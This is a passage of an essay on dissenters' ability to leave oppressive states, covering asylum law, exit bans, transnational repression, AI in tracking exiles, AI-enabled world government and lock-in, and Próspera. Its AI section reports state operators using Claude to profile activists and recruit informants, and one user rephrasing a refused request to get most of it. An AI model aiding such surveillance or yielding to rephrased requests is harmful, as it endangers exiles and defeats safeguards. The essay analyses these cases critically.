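The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A state that has joined the convention may not send them back to a place where they would face that danger. It can make exceptions for people who threaten its security or have committed very serious crimes, but the Convention against Torture forbids returning anyone to torture.

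Governments can avoid the rule against returning refugees to persecution by stopping people before they arrive. In 1993 the US Supreme Court allowed the coast guard to return Haitians it had intercepted at sea without hearing their claims. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in 2012, when it ruled against Italy for returning migrants to Libya.

The Refugee Convention covers persecution for religion and political opinion, so a modern Servetus would have a strong claim to asylum. Officials used to tell some applicants that they would be safe at home if they were discreet. Britain's Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2010, in a case about gay men from Iran and Cameroon. Two years later it held that Zimbabweans without political opinions should not have to feign loyalty to the ruling party. Britain can therefore no longer refuse dissenters asylum on the grounds that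 they could avoid persecution by keeping quiet.

Conscientious objectors have more trouble, because most states regard conscription as an ordinary duty. In 2003 Britain's highest court refused asylum to two Kurdish men who would have gone to prison in Turkey for refusing military service. The court found no settled international right to refuse, so it did not count the punishment as persecution. European human rights judges have since recognised conscientious objection, but asylum decisions still vary. European Union law also protects people who would have to take part in war crimes. André Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic who deserted in Germany rather than return to Iraq, tried to rely on this rule and failed. The rule may help pacifists even less, because it depends on how a particular army behaves.

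Asylum law doesn't protect dissenters whom the government leaves alone. Someone who considers their country's prisons or slaughterhouses monstrous can't claim asylum merely to live under better laws. If they break into a farm to free the animals, being prosecuted usually doesn't count as persecution, provided that the court treats them like any other burglar.

### Exit bans

Some critics cannot leave. On 13 November 2026 Israeli authorities stopped Shawan Jabarin, head of the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, as he tried to cross from the occupied West Bank into Jordan, and told him he was under a travel ban. Front Line Defenders' *Travel ban issued against human rights defender Shawan Jabarin* notes that he had faced earlier bans and years of threats linked to his work.

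Saudi Arabia uses exit bans to control released prisoners. It jailed Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, for tweets supporting women's rights. On her release, it banned her from travelling for eight years, which stopped her returning to Britain. In *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent*, Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi (2026) call such bans a form of "quasi-detention". They also found that Algeria's security agencies issue bans without formal supervision by a judge. The journalist Mustapha Bendjama told them he had lost his sources because of his ban.

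Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to ban people from leaving because of what they did abroad. According to Mok's summary in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026), officials can keep a citizen in China for six months to three years after their return if they decide that the person's illegal activities abroad harmed national security or interests. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) says the regulation is meant to protect travellers' lawful rights as well as national security. But HRIC, a Chinese human rights group, points out that the process involves no charge, court or defence, and that people learn of the decision only once they are back in China.

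A Chinese student who attends a protest in London may therefore have to choose between staying abroad for good and risking a visit home, whereas Lutherans who emigrated under the Peace of Westphalia were free to return for visits.

The artist Gao Zhen, a permanent resident of the United States, visited relatives in China with his wife and son in 2024. The police arrested him over his satirical sculptures of Mao Zedong, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in August 2026, according to ArtAsiaPacific's *Gao Zhen Sentenced for Satirical Mao Sculptures* (2026). His wife and son have been unable to leave China since his arrest, according to Wiredesk's *Chinese artist Gao Zhen sentenced to three years for slandering heroes* (2026).

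A few people get out despite exit bans. In 2023 the activist Kwon Pyong, who was under an exit ban and had been to prison for wearing a T-shirt that mocked Xi Jinping, rode a jet ski from China to South Korea. Safeguard Defenders reports that he carried a compass, binoculars and barrels of spare fuel. South Korea then prosecuted him for entering illegally.

### Pursuit abroad

Transnational repression is a government's use of threats, violence or legal pressure against its critics abroad. Belarusian embassies refuse to renew exiles' passports, which can leave the exiles unable to travel or extend a residence permit. Nicaragua has stripped critics of their citizenship. Governments can also read an exile's messages by infecting the exile's phone with spyware. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* cites an American intelligence estimate that at least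 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, though not all of them will have used it on exiles.

Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, gives governments another way to reach their critics. A member can ask it to issue a red notice, a request to find and provisionally arrest someone for extradition. Nelson Hackett's owner used the same method when he accused Hackett of theft, but red notices work in far more countries. Interpol's rules forbid political cases, but it generally presumes that a member's request is sound. It has 45 people to check other alerts and more than 10,000 red notices a year, which is about one red notice per person every working day.

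*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026), a report for the American monitoring organisation Freedom House, gives examples of requests that got past Interpol's checks. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova on a red notice in 2022. Polish border guards held her again in 2025 on the same notice, which Interpol did not cancel until 2026. Leaked documents showed that Interpol approved 90 percent of Russia's requests even after introducing extra checks on them. Targets who complained won about half the time.

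The most direct method is abduction, which is much easier when the host government helps. In November 2024 the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye disappeared in Nairobi, where he was attending a book launch, and reappeared in custody in Uganda. Kenya denied involvement for six months, then admitted that its officers had helped. Besigye is now on trial for treason. Human rights groups warn of a "swap market" in Southeast Asia, in which governments return one another's exiles (Mahtani, 2026, *Pro-democracy activists increasingly vulnerable to authoritarian governments in Asia*).

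### Forty Uyghurs in Thailand

In 2014 Thai police found more than 300 Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China, who were trying to reach Turkey. In 2015 Thailand let about 170 of them, mostly women and children, go on to Turkey, and sent 109 others to China, which has since held Uyghurs in mass detention. The rest of the group stayed in immigration detention in Thailand, with little access to lawyers or doctors, and several of them died.

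In early 2025 the remaining men went on hunger strike after learning that Thailand might deport them. Other countries had offered to take them, and the UN refugee agency had asked to see them. On 27 February Thailand sent 40 of them to China. The Thai government said China had promised the men would be safe. Thailand is a party to the Convention against Torture but not to the Refugee Convention.

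A deputy foreign minister said the decision to deport had spared Thailand "retaliation from China". Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan note that in the following months China promised investment in Thai farming, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. The timing doesn't prove that the investment was payment for the deportation. The United States responded to the deportation by restricting visas for the Thai officials responsible.

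Having many states in the world does little to help a person who is locked up in one of them. The men had got out of China, and countries with different laws were willing to admit them. They failed to find refuge because Thailand, which held them, had more to fear from China than from the governments offering to help.

### What the counts include

Freedom House recorded 126 physical incidents of transnational repression in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. Over half of the 126 took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, and 14 took place in Europe. Its database holds 1,375 incidents since 2014, by at least 54 governments. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* reports that 30 governments were active in 2025, compared with 23 in 2024 according to its earlier report, *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational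 Repression* (2025).

This rise could reflect better reporting as well as more repression. A single event can also greatly change the yearly total. If the database counts each of the 40 men from Thailand separately, they make up almost a third of the 2025 incidents.

The count covers only direct physical acts, so it leaves out spyware, online harassment, cancelled passports and threats to relatives, which are probably far more common. It also relies on cases that become public. Freedom House linked 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol. GYH (2026), a law firm, points out that in 2024 Interpol's review body found 322 cases in which data broke Interpol's rules or a government refused to help check the data. Not all of those cases were political, but 11 surely understates how often governments misuse the system.

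### AI in the pursuit of exiles

Following exiles used to require people who spoke the right languages and had time to read everything. AI reduces the need for both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes accounts the company banned for using its AI model, Claude, to spy on people, and links several of them to the Chinese and Iranian states, with varying confidence.

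A local state security bureau in China used Claude for daily briefings on activists abroad. It asked for the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Much of this would have been publicly advertised, so Claude mainly saved the officials time. In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude for work they could not have done alone, sorting messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters there. The operator picked out those with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang, then had Claude write to potential recruits in Syrian dialect and translate their replies. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and exile accounts.

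Claude refused some of these requests, but in one case the user rephrased the request and got most of what they wanted. A ban also doesn't stop a government from using models it runs on its own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese police official who wrote that his colleagues were using locally run Chinese models for monitoring and profiling, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

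Host governments also use AI at their borders. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. Since December 2025, American border officers have been able to photograph all foreigners entering or leaving the country and use software to compare their faces with stored pictures. Such systems catch criminals who use false papers, but they would also have caught Servetus, who used a false name.

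### Do exiles fall silent?

Threats to relatives can silence exiles without stopping anyone from leaving. In the earlier example, staying does a person 100 units of harm, moving does 30, and a forced return would add 200. With a 10 percent chance of return, the expected harm from leaving is 50, so the person goes. Now suppose the government punishes the families of exiles who criticise it, and the person counts that as another 60. Leaving and speaking out then does 110 units of harm, which is worse than staying, but leaving and keeping quiet still does only 50. The person therefore leaves and keeps quiet, as an immigrant rather than an émigré in Hirschman's terms.

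The sociologist Dana Moss found that many Libyans and Syrians in Britain and the United States opposed their governments but avoided politics for years before the uprisings of 2011, because they feared informers among their fellow exiles and reprisals against relatives at home. Many spoke out once the uprisings began, some because their relatives had already fled or come to harm.

Online harassment seems to work less reliably. The Chinese police official's unit used fake obituaries for a living activist, and its operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements had broken the law. He claimed in status reports that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether, but officials have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success in such reports. By his own figures, fewer than 150 of the unit's roughly 50,000 posts on Western platforms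 drew more than 300 shares or comments. Three of the accounts it had targeted were still active when OpenAI checked in November 2025, although X had restricted one of them.

One of the three belongs to Li Ying, an exile known as Teacher Li, who publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. The Russian news site Meduza has lasted even longer. Its founders set it up in Latvia in 2014, much as Mazzini published *Young Italy* from Marseille. Russia has blocked the site and made it a crime to work with it. In 2023 someone infected its publisher's phone with spyware while she was in Germany, but it still publishes. Pousadela (2026), in *Transnational Repression*, describes a smaller success. In August 2026 the city legislature in Buenos Aires cancelled the venue for a human rights conference after China's ambassador complained about the Uyghur speakers, and the organisers held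 it elsewhere.

These examples are biased towards success, because exiles who gave up are much harder to find than those who are still publishing.

### Governments that protect exiles and deport them

Some host states protect exiles from foreign agents. In October 2025 French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of planning to kill him. The same month, an American court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years each for plotting to murder a journalist on behalf of Iran. Vaughan, Bromund and Rawls (2026) report in *State-Level Legislation on Transnational Repression in the United States* that American state legislatures are also increasingly acting against transnational repression.

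But police protection reaches very few people, and immigration officials can undo it. In 2025 the United States deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. The United States also sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including Christian converts and people who had protested for women's rights. According to a legal aid group, American officials first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees and urge them to go home. Freedom House could not find out what happened to them after they landed, and it leaves such cases out of its count.

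## Whether AI and global governance would close exit

A government that hunts its exiles abroad still needs help from other governments, and some refuse. If one authority ruled everywhere, dissenters would have no other government to flee to. Leaving would also achieve much less if every state enforced the same rules, or if AI did so much of the work that rulers no longer cared who left. None of this has happened yet, and some arguments that it could are much stronger than others.

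### From an AI project to a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar describe how a single AI project could end up ruling the world. They begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The first project to build it must decide whose wishes it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The AGI can then do AI research. This might cause an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress, and leave the project with far more capable systems than anyone else has.

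Such a project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. It might still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar present this as unfinished work and accept that AI progress may hit bottlenecks or that competitors may soon catch up. How much a lead matters depends largely on how fast AI improves. If the leading project is six months ahead and AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself instead of fading.

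Other powers could also step in before the gap grew too wide. A company's home government has an army and could take the company over. If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make AI chips, until they got a copy of the model. An alliance of governments would be the hardest to stop, because it would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain.

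MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer an alliance of democracies to run the project. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, which would help people living under the alliance. But a stronger alliance leaves fewer independent states able to shelter people it wants returned. Under their proposal, the alliance would promise outside countries a share of the benefits and respect for their sovereignty. A country that could no longer defend itself might reasonably doubt that promise.

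They also suggest that the members agree on temporary rules and commit to renegotiating them after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964. The United States held a majority of the votes under the temporary rules and gave it up under the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. But the Americans needed foreign partners, because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. A project that could run the world economy by itself would have much less reason to keep its promise to renegotiate.

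### What rivals do to a dictatorship

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain why totalitarian governments have not lasted longer. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened only under new leaders, such as Khrushchev, who released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping, who moved China towards a market economy.

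Caplan thinks these leaders changed course largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by shutting out the world, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind and may eventually lose a war. A world government could stagnate for centuries without a rival to overtake it, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with.

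If Caplan is right, foreign countries can help people who never reach them. But the evidence is thin, as he says himself, because the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together and hardly count as separate cases. North Korea is also a difficult example for him. One family has ruled it since 1948, even though neighboring South Korea is much richer and its people speak the same language.

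Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but they imply, though he did not say so, that he gave a single world government at most about a 20 percent chance of forming within the first thousand years, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5 percent.

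He expected any such government to form gradually and by consent, much as the European Union had. In a footnote he dismissed the idea that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread the secret too quickly. This is a good objection if AI improves slowly, but in a fast intelligence explosion, rivals might know exactly what the leader had done and still be unable to catch up.

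### Rulers who never die

AI could also solve the problem of succession, which Caplan considered the main weakness of totalitarian rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2022) argues that AGI would make lock-in technically possible, meaning that no one could displace a set of values or rulers for a very long time. Regimes have fallen because leaders died, officials changed their minds or soldiers switched sides. An institution that relied on loyal AI systems would need none of these people. It could store its founders' values in systems that do not age and keep copies in many places.

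Those systems might still change their values as they learned new things, so the institution could start fresh copies of the original system before each important decision and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of drifting from the original values, the chance that most of them drift is about 0.03 percent with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. But this works only if the copies drift independently, and an argument that persuades one copy to abandon its values may well persuade all of them. Finnveden and his co-authors would therefore give the copies different summaries of the evidence, and they admit that a very cautious institution might have to ban some kinds of philosophy altogether. Such a ban would probably cover many arguments for moral reform.

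A "dominant institution" is one with unchallenged military and economic power. To stay in power, it would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a rival power, or escaping to parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor critics who could never threaten it, so moral dissenters might have complete freedom of speech but no hope of changing anything.

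It could also afford to watch everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that, at 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year to watch one person constantly. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every ten years. After one more decade at those rates, watching one person would cost between about $290 and $14,600 a year.

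Finnveden and his co-authors claim that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure that AI systems will keep their values than that such systems could fend off rivals. They also point out that lock-in could protect good things. People might build an institution that nobody could overthrow but whose policies voters could still change. Such an institution could also guarantee everyone's right to leave their community, as the central authority does in Nozick's framework.

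In August 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib replied to such fears in *Liberalism Forever*. They point out that no dominant institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people used to these protections would agree to give them up for good.

This is a strong reply to the idea that countries would negotiate their way into lock-in, but it is weaker against MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, in which the leading project would not need anyone's agreement. The historical record is also less reassuring than it seems, because no past empire had AGI, and nobody could have governed the whole world before modern communications and transport.

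Goldstein and Salib add that lock-in might matter less than people think, because markets under democratic control serve people's preferences even when the people are selfish. This argument misses a moral dissenter's main worry. People who can't buy things or vote have little influence over markets and elections. In 1850 the cotton market responded to planters and mill owners, and the preferences of the people picking the cotton counted for almost nothing. If such a wrong were locked in, it could continue indefinitely even in an efficient economy.

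### Movement inside a world state

Ilya Somin, the advocate of foot voting, opposes world government because nobody could leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he warns that even a democratic world government could become a dictatorship, and gives an example in which the chance of this is 1 percent each year. He mistakenly puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, which is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The correct figure is about 63 percent, which makes his argument stronger.

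Separate states would not be individually safer. Suppose there are ten, each with the same yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship, and none ever recovers. Each would have a 63 percent chance of falling within a century, so about six of them probably would. But the chance that all ten had fallen would be only 0.63¹⁰, or about 1 percent, so there would almost certainly be a refuge somewhere. The risks are linked, however, since dictators often help one another and a war or depression can strike many countries at once. The chance of losing every refuge would therefore be higher than 1 percent, though still far below 63 percent.

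Somin concedes that a world government might also make it easier to escape a bad regional law, by opening the borders between its regions and letting them make many of their own laws. He does not count on this, because many national governments restrict movement even within their own countries.

People escaping American slavery could reach Ohio more easily than Canada, but they were less safe there because Ohio belonged to the same federation as the slave states. Similarly, a world federation could open its internal borders and still require every region to send back people another region wanted. Someone facing punishment at home might be safer in a distant country with strict visa rules but no duty to return them.

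Goldstein and Salib imagine a looser arrangement, with many levels of government, for a civilisation spread across many planets. The wider a level reaches, the less it demands. The widest might do little more than keep the peace, while each planet made most of its own laws. Somin doubts that such limits would last, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. The European Union is more encouraging. It has gained a great deal of power over its members, but its treaties let them leave, as Britain did in 2020.

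### The same rules everywhere

Exit can lose its value even among hundreds of independent states if they all punish the same thing, as Servetus found. Caplan extends this idea with George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world. Since all three are equally miserable, none makes the others look bad. He thinks this arrangement could be nearly as durable as a single world government, and that the greatest threat to it would be a region that broke away and became freer.

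Governments can also agree on common rules to make leaving less attractive. Somin's example is the minimum tax of 15 percent that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed for multinational companies. Suppose a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. Shifting the profit to a country with a 5 percent tax would save the company €20 million. With a minimum of 15 percent, the company would save only €10 million, and the high-tax country would have less reason to lower its rate.

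About 140 governments supported the plan, but Somin thought it was unlikely to succeed without a powerful international body to enforce it. He was partly right. The European Union, Britain and Japan have since introduced the tax, while the United States obtained an exemption for its own multinationals. Countries can adopt a common rule without a world government, though a very powerful country can often refuse it.

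Even a small country can sometimes refuse a global rule. A United Nations treaty of 1961 required its members to end the chewing of coca leaf, an old custom in the Andes. Bolivia withdrew from the treaty and rejoined in 2013 on condition that it could allow the practice, and too few countries objected to block this condition. It surely helped that they had little to lose from coca chewing in Bolivia. States can withdraw from treaties, whereas a region of a world government might have no legal way out.

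Somin offers agreements between major powers as a safer alternative to world government. He notes that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China could do most of what is needed on climate change by themselves, and that countries protected the ozone layer through a treaty. But the same few powers could also close most of the world's refuges by agreeing on a common policy, even if they meant no harm. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that humanity might spend a long period, perhaps centuries, thinking about its values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Goldstein and Salib worry that this "long reflection" would require bans on AI development and space settlement. The delay would be meant to improve people's moral views, but a group that disagreed with the bans could not leave to live differently.

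Common rules can also end wrongs, as wider enforcement ended the Atlantic slave trade. For a dissenter, it therefore matters which practices the rules cover and whether anyone can still try an alternative.

### When opting out endangers everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best case for closing some exits. Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. A few people would have used them, and no city would have been safe. He argued that if humanity ever discovers a technology like this, it could survive only with policing strong enough to stop almost anyone from using it, and with global governance strong enough to stop any country from refusing to cooperate.

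Luther survived because he needed only one ruler willing to protect him. But if one careless ruler can cause a global disaster, having more rulers also raises the risk. Suppose each country has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of causing one. With 10 countries, the yearly risk to the world is about 1 percent. With 200, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

Bostrom's argument applies only to practices that can harm people far outside the place that allows them. It would justify a worldwide ban on making certain weapons but not a worldwide rule about religion or marriage. Enforcement might go beyond those limits, however, because inspectors who can search every laboratory and home for a dangerous virus could also search for forbidden books, and a later government might order them to do so.

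Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of disaster will lead people to accept a world government that then becomes totalitarian. In a blog post on Econlib (2008), he called totalitarianism the greater threat. But he accepts that a small risk of it would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, so the disagreement is partly about probabilities. On his figures, moving from today's number of countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of a thousand-year tyranny. If such a tyranny is as bad as the disaster, world government is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than that over the same period. Someone who thinks dangerous technologies are very likely, or that a world government would probably remain decent, can reach the opposite conclusion by the same method.

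### Rulers who no longer need people

Most governments want to keep their people, who work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Suppose a worker pays €10,000 a year in tax and uses €7,000 worth of public services. If that worker emigrates, the government loses €3,000 a year. Now suppose AI takes over the job, and the former worker pays no tax but still uses the same services. The government would save €7,000 a year if this person left.

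If AI replaced workers, countries would also have less reason to admit dissenters. Frederick William welcomed the Huguenots partly because he needed them. A ruler whose factories ran on AI would have only sympathy as a reason to let refugees in. People could still be free to leave the worst countries but find that no other country would take them. AI might make some countries rich enough to admit refugees with almost no sacrifice, but wealth alone probably won't persuade them to do so, since today's rich countries take far fewer people than they could afford to.

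*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, applies similar reasoning to people who stay, arguing that states that live mainly on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to represent their citizens. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a related danger, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers this unlikely but very serious, and thinks AI could instead bring great abundance and freedom.

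Goldstein and Salib think *Gradual Disempowerment* draws the wrong lesson from oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work the argument relies on, described governments that rely on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If citizens own the AI systems, the government has to tax those citizens, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut the systems down. Redistribution could also spread ownership more widely, making the government depend on more people. People may also keep well-paid jobs for longer than expected, because employers will still pay them if there is more valuable work than AI systems can get through.

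This answer protects owners much better than it protects everyone else. Like the merchants in Montesquieu's account, someone who owns valuable AI systems might be able to move them abroad, at least by copying the software. A dissenter who owned nothing could not threaten to do this, and the government would lose nothing if they left.

Goldstein and Salib also say that if one company owned all the AI, a democratic government could easily seize it and share out the proceeds. If so, the owner's power to resist taxes can't be much of a safeguard. After the seizure, the government would own its main source of income, as oil states do, and only elections would make it listen to citizens. Goldstein and Salib cite Norway as a democracy that responds to its people despite its oil wealth. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and elections mainly protect majorities. A leader can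 win without the votes of a small moral minority, so its members would have lost the power to threaten to leave without gaining much influence through elections.

Governments have also needed people to enforce their orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes warn the people they are supposed to arrest. Loyal AI systems would remove this limit on governments' power too. Goldstein and Salib offer two replies, neither of which would help a peaceful dissenter much: AI systems may have goals of their own, so rulers might have to bargain with them, and cheap new weapons could give rulers more reason to fear their citizens.

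### AI agreements in late 2026

No existing AI agreement comes close to a world government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws only vaguely and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

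The accord covers American companies and places no duties on any other government. Governments have gone further in agreeing on economic goals. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), issued four weeks earlier, presents AI as a way to raise productivity and revive industry, and discusses what it will mean for workers.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a more ambitious proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits together and that each further step would first require safeguards.

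Limits like these could help keep exit open. If no project could get far ahead of the others, none could easily turn a lead of a few months into control of the world, and people might remain useful to their rulers for longer. Altman and Brockman cite preventing concentrated power as one benefit of competition.

But the limits would have to apply wherever a company could build advanced AI. Otherwise a developer that disliked them could move to a country that had not agreed, much as slave traders sailed under the flags of other countries. Governments would have to close exit for AI projects while leaving it open for people. That seems possible, since a large data centre is much easier to find than a fugitive, and inspectors could monitor the chips without reading anyone's private messages. It would be harder if dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers, because enforcing the limits would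 then mean searching people's homes.

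## New territories: chartered zones, sea platforms and space settlements

If existing states all came to enforce the same rules, dissenters might still try to found a place of their own. Religious emigrants did this in Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, on land where other people already lived. Almost all habitable land now belongs to some state, so would-be founders have asked governments for special zones, built on the sea, or planned settlements in space. Like any refuge, a new place needs different rules, a way to reach it, permission to enter and safety from pursuit.

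### Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, with a second site on the mainland at La Ceiba. Erick Brimen, an American with a background in investment banking, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, founded the company behind it in 2017. Much of what follows comes from Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company's pleading in its legal case against Honduras. It quotes the relevant laws at length, but the company interprets them in its own favour.

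In 2013 Honduras amended three articles of its constitution to allow self-governing zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, hoping to attract investment and jobs. A zone in a populated area needed a referendum and a two-thirds vote in Congress. In thinly populated areas along the Caribbean coast, landowners could bring their land into a zone with a notary's declaration and an entry in a register. A 21-member national committee approved Próspera in December 2017, beginning with a plot of less than five acres. By January 2022 the zone covered 1,006 acres, or about four square kilometres.

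The zone could collect taxes, write its own commercial and labour rules, and have its own courts, police, prisons and schools. Its rules now run to more than 4,000 pages, and its charter caps total taxes at 7.5 percent of the zone's output. Honduras kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports. Honduran extradition laws also applied in the zone, as did the Honduran criminal code unless Congress approved another.

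The company had considerable influence over how the zone was run. It nominated the chief executive, who had to be Honduran, and the national committee then made the appointment. The company and the residents chose the members of a council that approved new rules. Other landowners could join only with the company's consent. Every resident had to sign an "agreement of coexistence" with the zone and a contract with its service provider, which the company had set up.

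### Repeal, arbitration and a treason complaint

The Honduran Supreme Court unanimously upheld the zones in 2014. But Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish them, and in April 2022 Congress repealed the law that governed them. Removing them from the constitution required two-thirds majorities in two successive sessions, which Castro's allies never won. In 2024 the Supreme Court, with different judges, ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The company accuses Castro's government of packing the court. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, explains that the judges thought the zones' autonomy interfered with how the country organises its territory, justice and economy.

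The company had already taken Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Its case depends on promises that the rules would last. The law on the zones protected the rights of residents and investors for at least ten years after any repeal. A treaty with Kuwait gave Kuwaiti investors fifty years of protection, and the company claims the same period because Honduras had guaranteed everyone in the zones the best terms it gave any foreign investor.

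In early 2024 the claim was close to $10.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024). By October 2025 the company was asking for $1.63 billion. Its experts estimate that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the government's actions and is worth $63.7 million after them, and the claim is the difference. Alternatively, the company asks the tribunal to restore its rights and compensate it for losses in the meantime.

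Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but its new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention on 6 March 2026. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that Indigenous and human rights organisations opposed the return. Honduras argues, among other things, that Próspera was never lawfully established. The tribunal refused to rule on such objections separately in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued on 19 March, so it will consider them with the rest of the case.

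The Honduran state has since cooperated with Próspera and tried to prosecute its officials. On 17 July 2026, according to Pineda, the economic development minister signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, the zone's chief executive, recognising Próspera as a go-between for foreign investors. Two months later, the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason against Colindres and a colleague who had taken an oath as the zone's "civil prosecutor". Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reports that the lawyers relied on the 2024 ruling, under which no appointment in the zone is valid. The day after the complaint was filed, Próspera asked the government for talks.

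The zones were still legally void in September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). But Próspera continues to operate, and in July it announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (La Prensa, *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, 2026).

### Whom Próspera could shelter

Próspera's charter promises freedom of speech, conscience and religion, which would matter greatly to someone fleeing a country without them. But the Honduran constitution already promises these freedoms, and many moral questions in the zone fall under Honduras's criminal code. Abortion, for example, is a crime in Honduras in all circumstances, so a woman could not legally end a pregnancy by going to the zone.

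The zone's rules differ much more on business and medicine. One company has offered an experimental gene therapy there for about $25,000. Some people believe that medical regulators kill patients by delaying treatments, which is a moral objection to a practice most of their society accepts. Próspera gives them somewhere to act on that belief. But hardly any government would imprison them for expressing it, so they need a refuge much less urgently than Castellio did.

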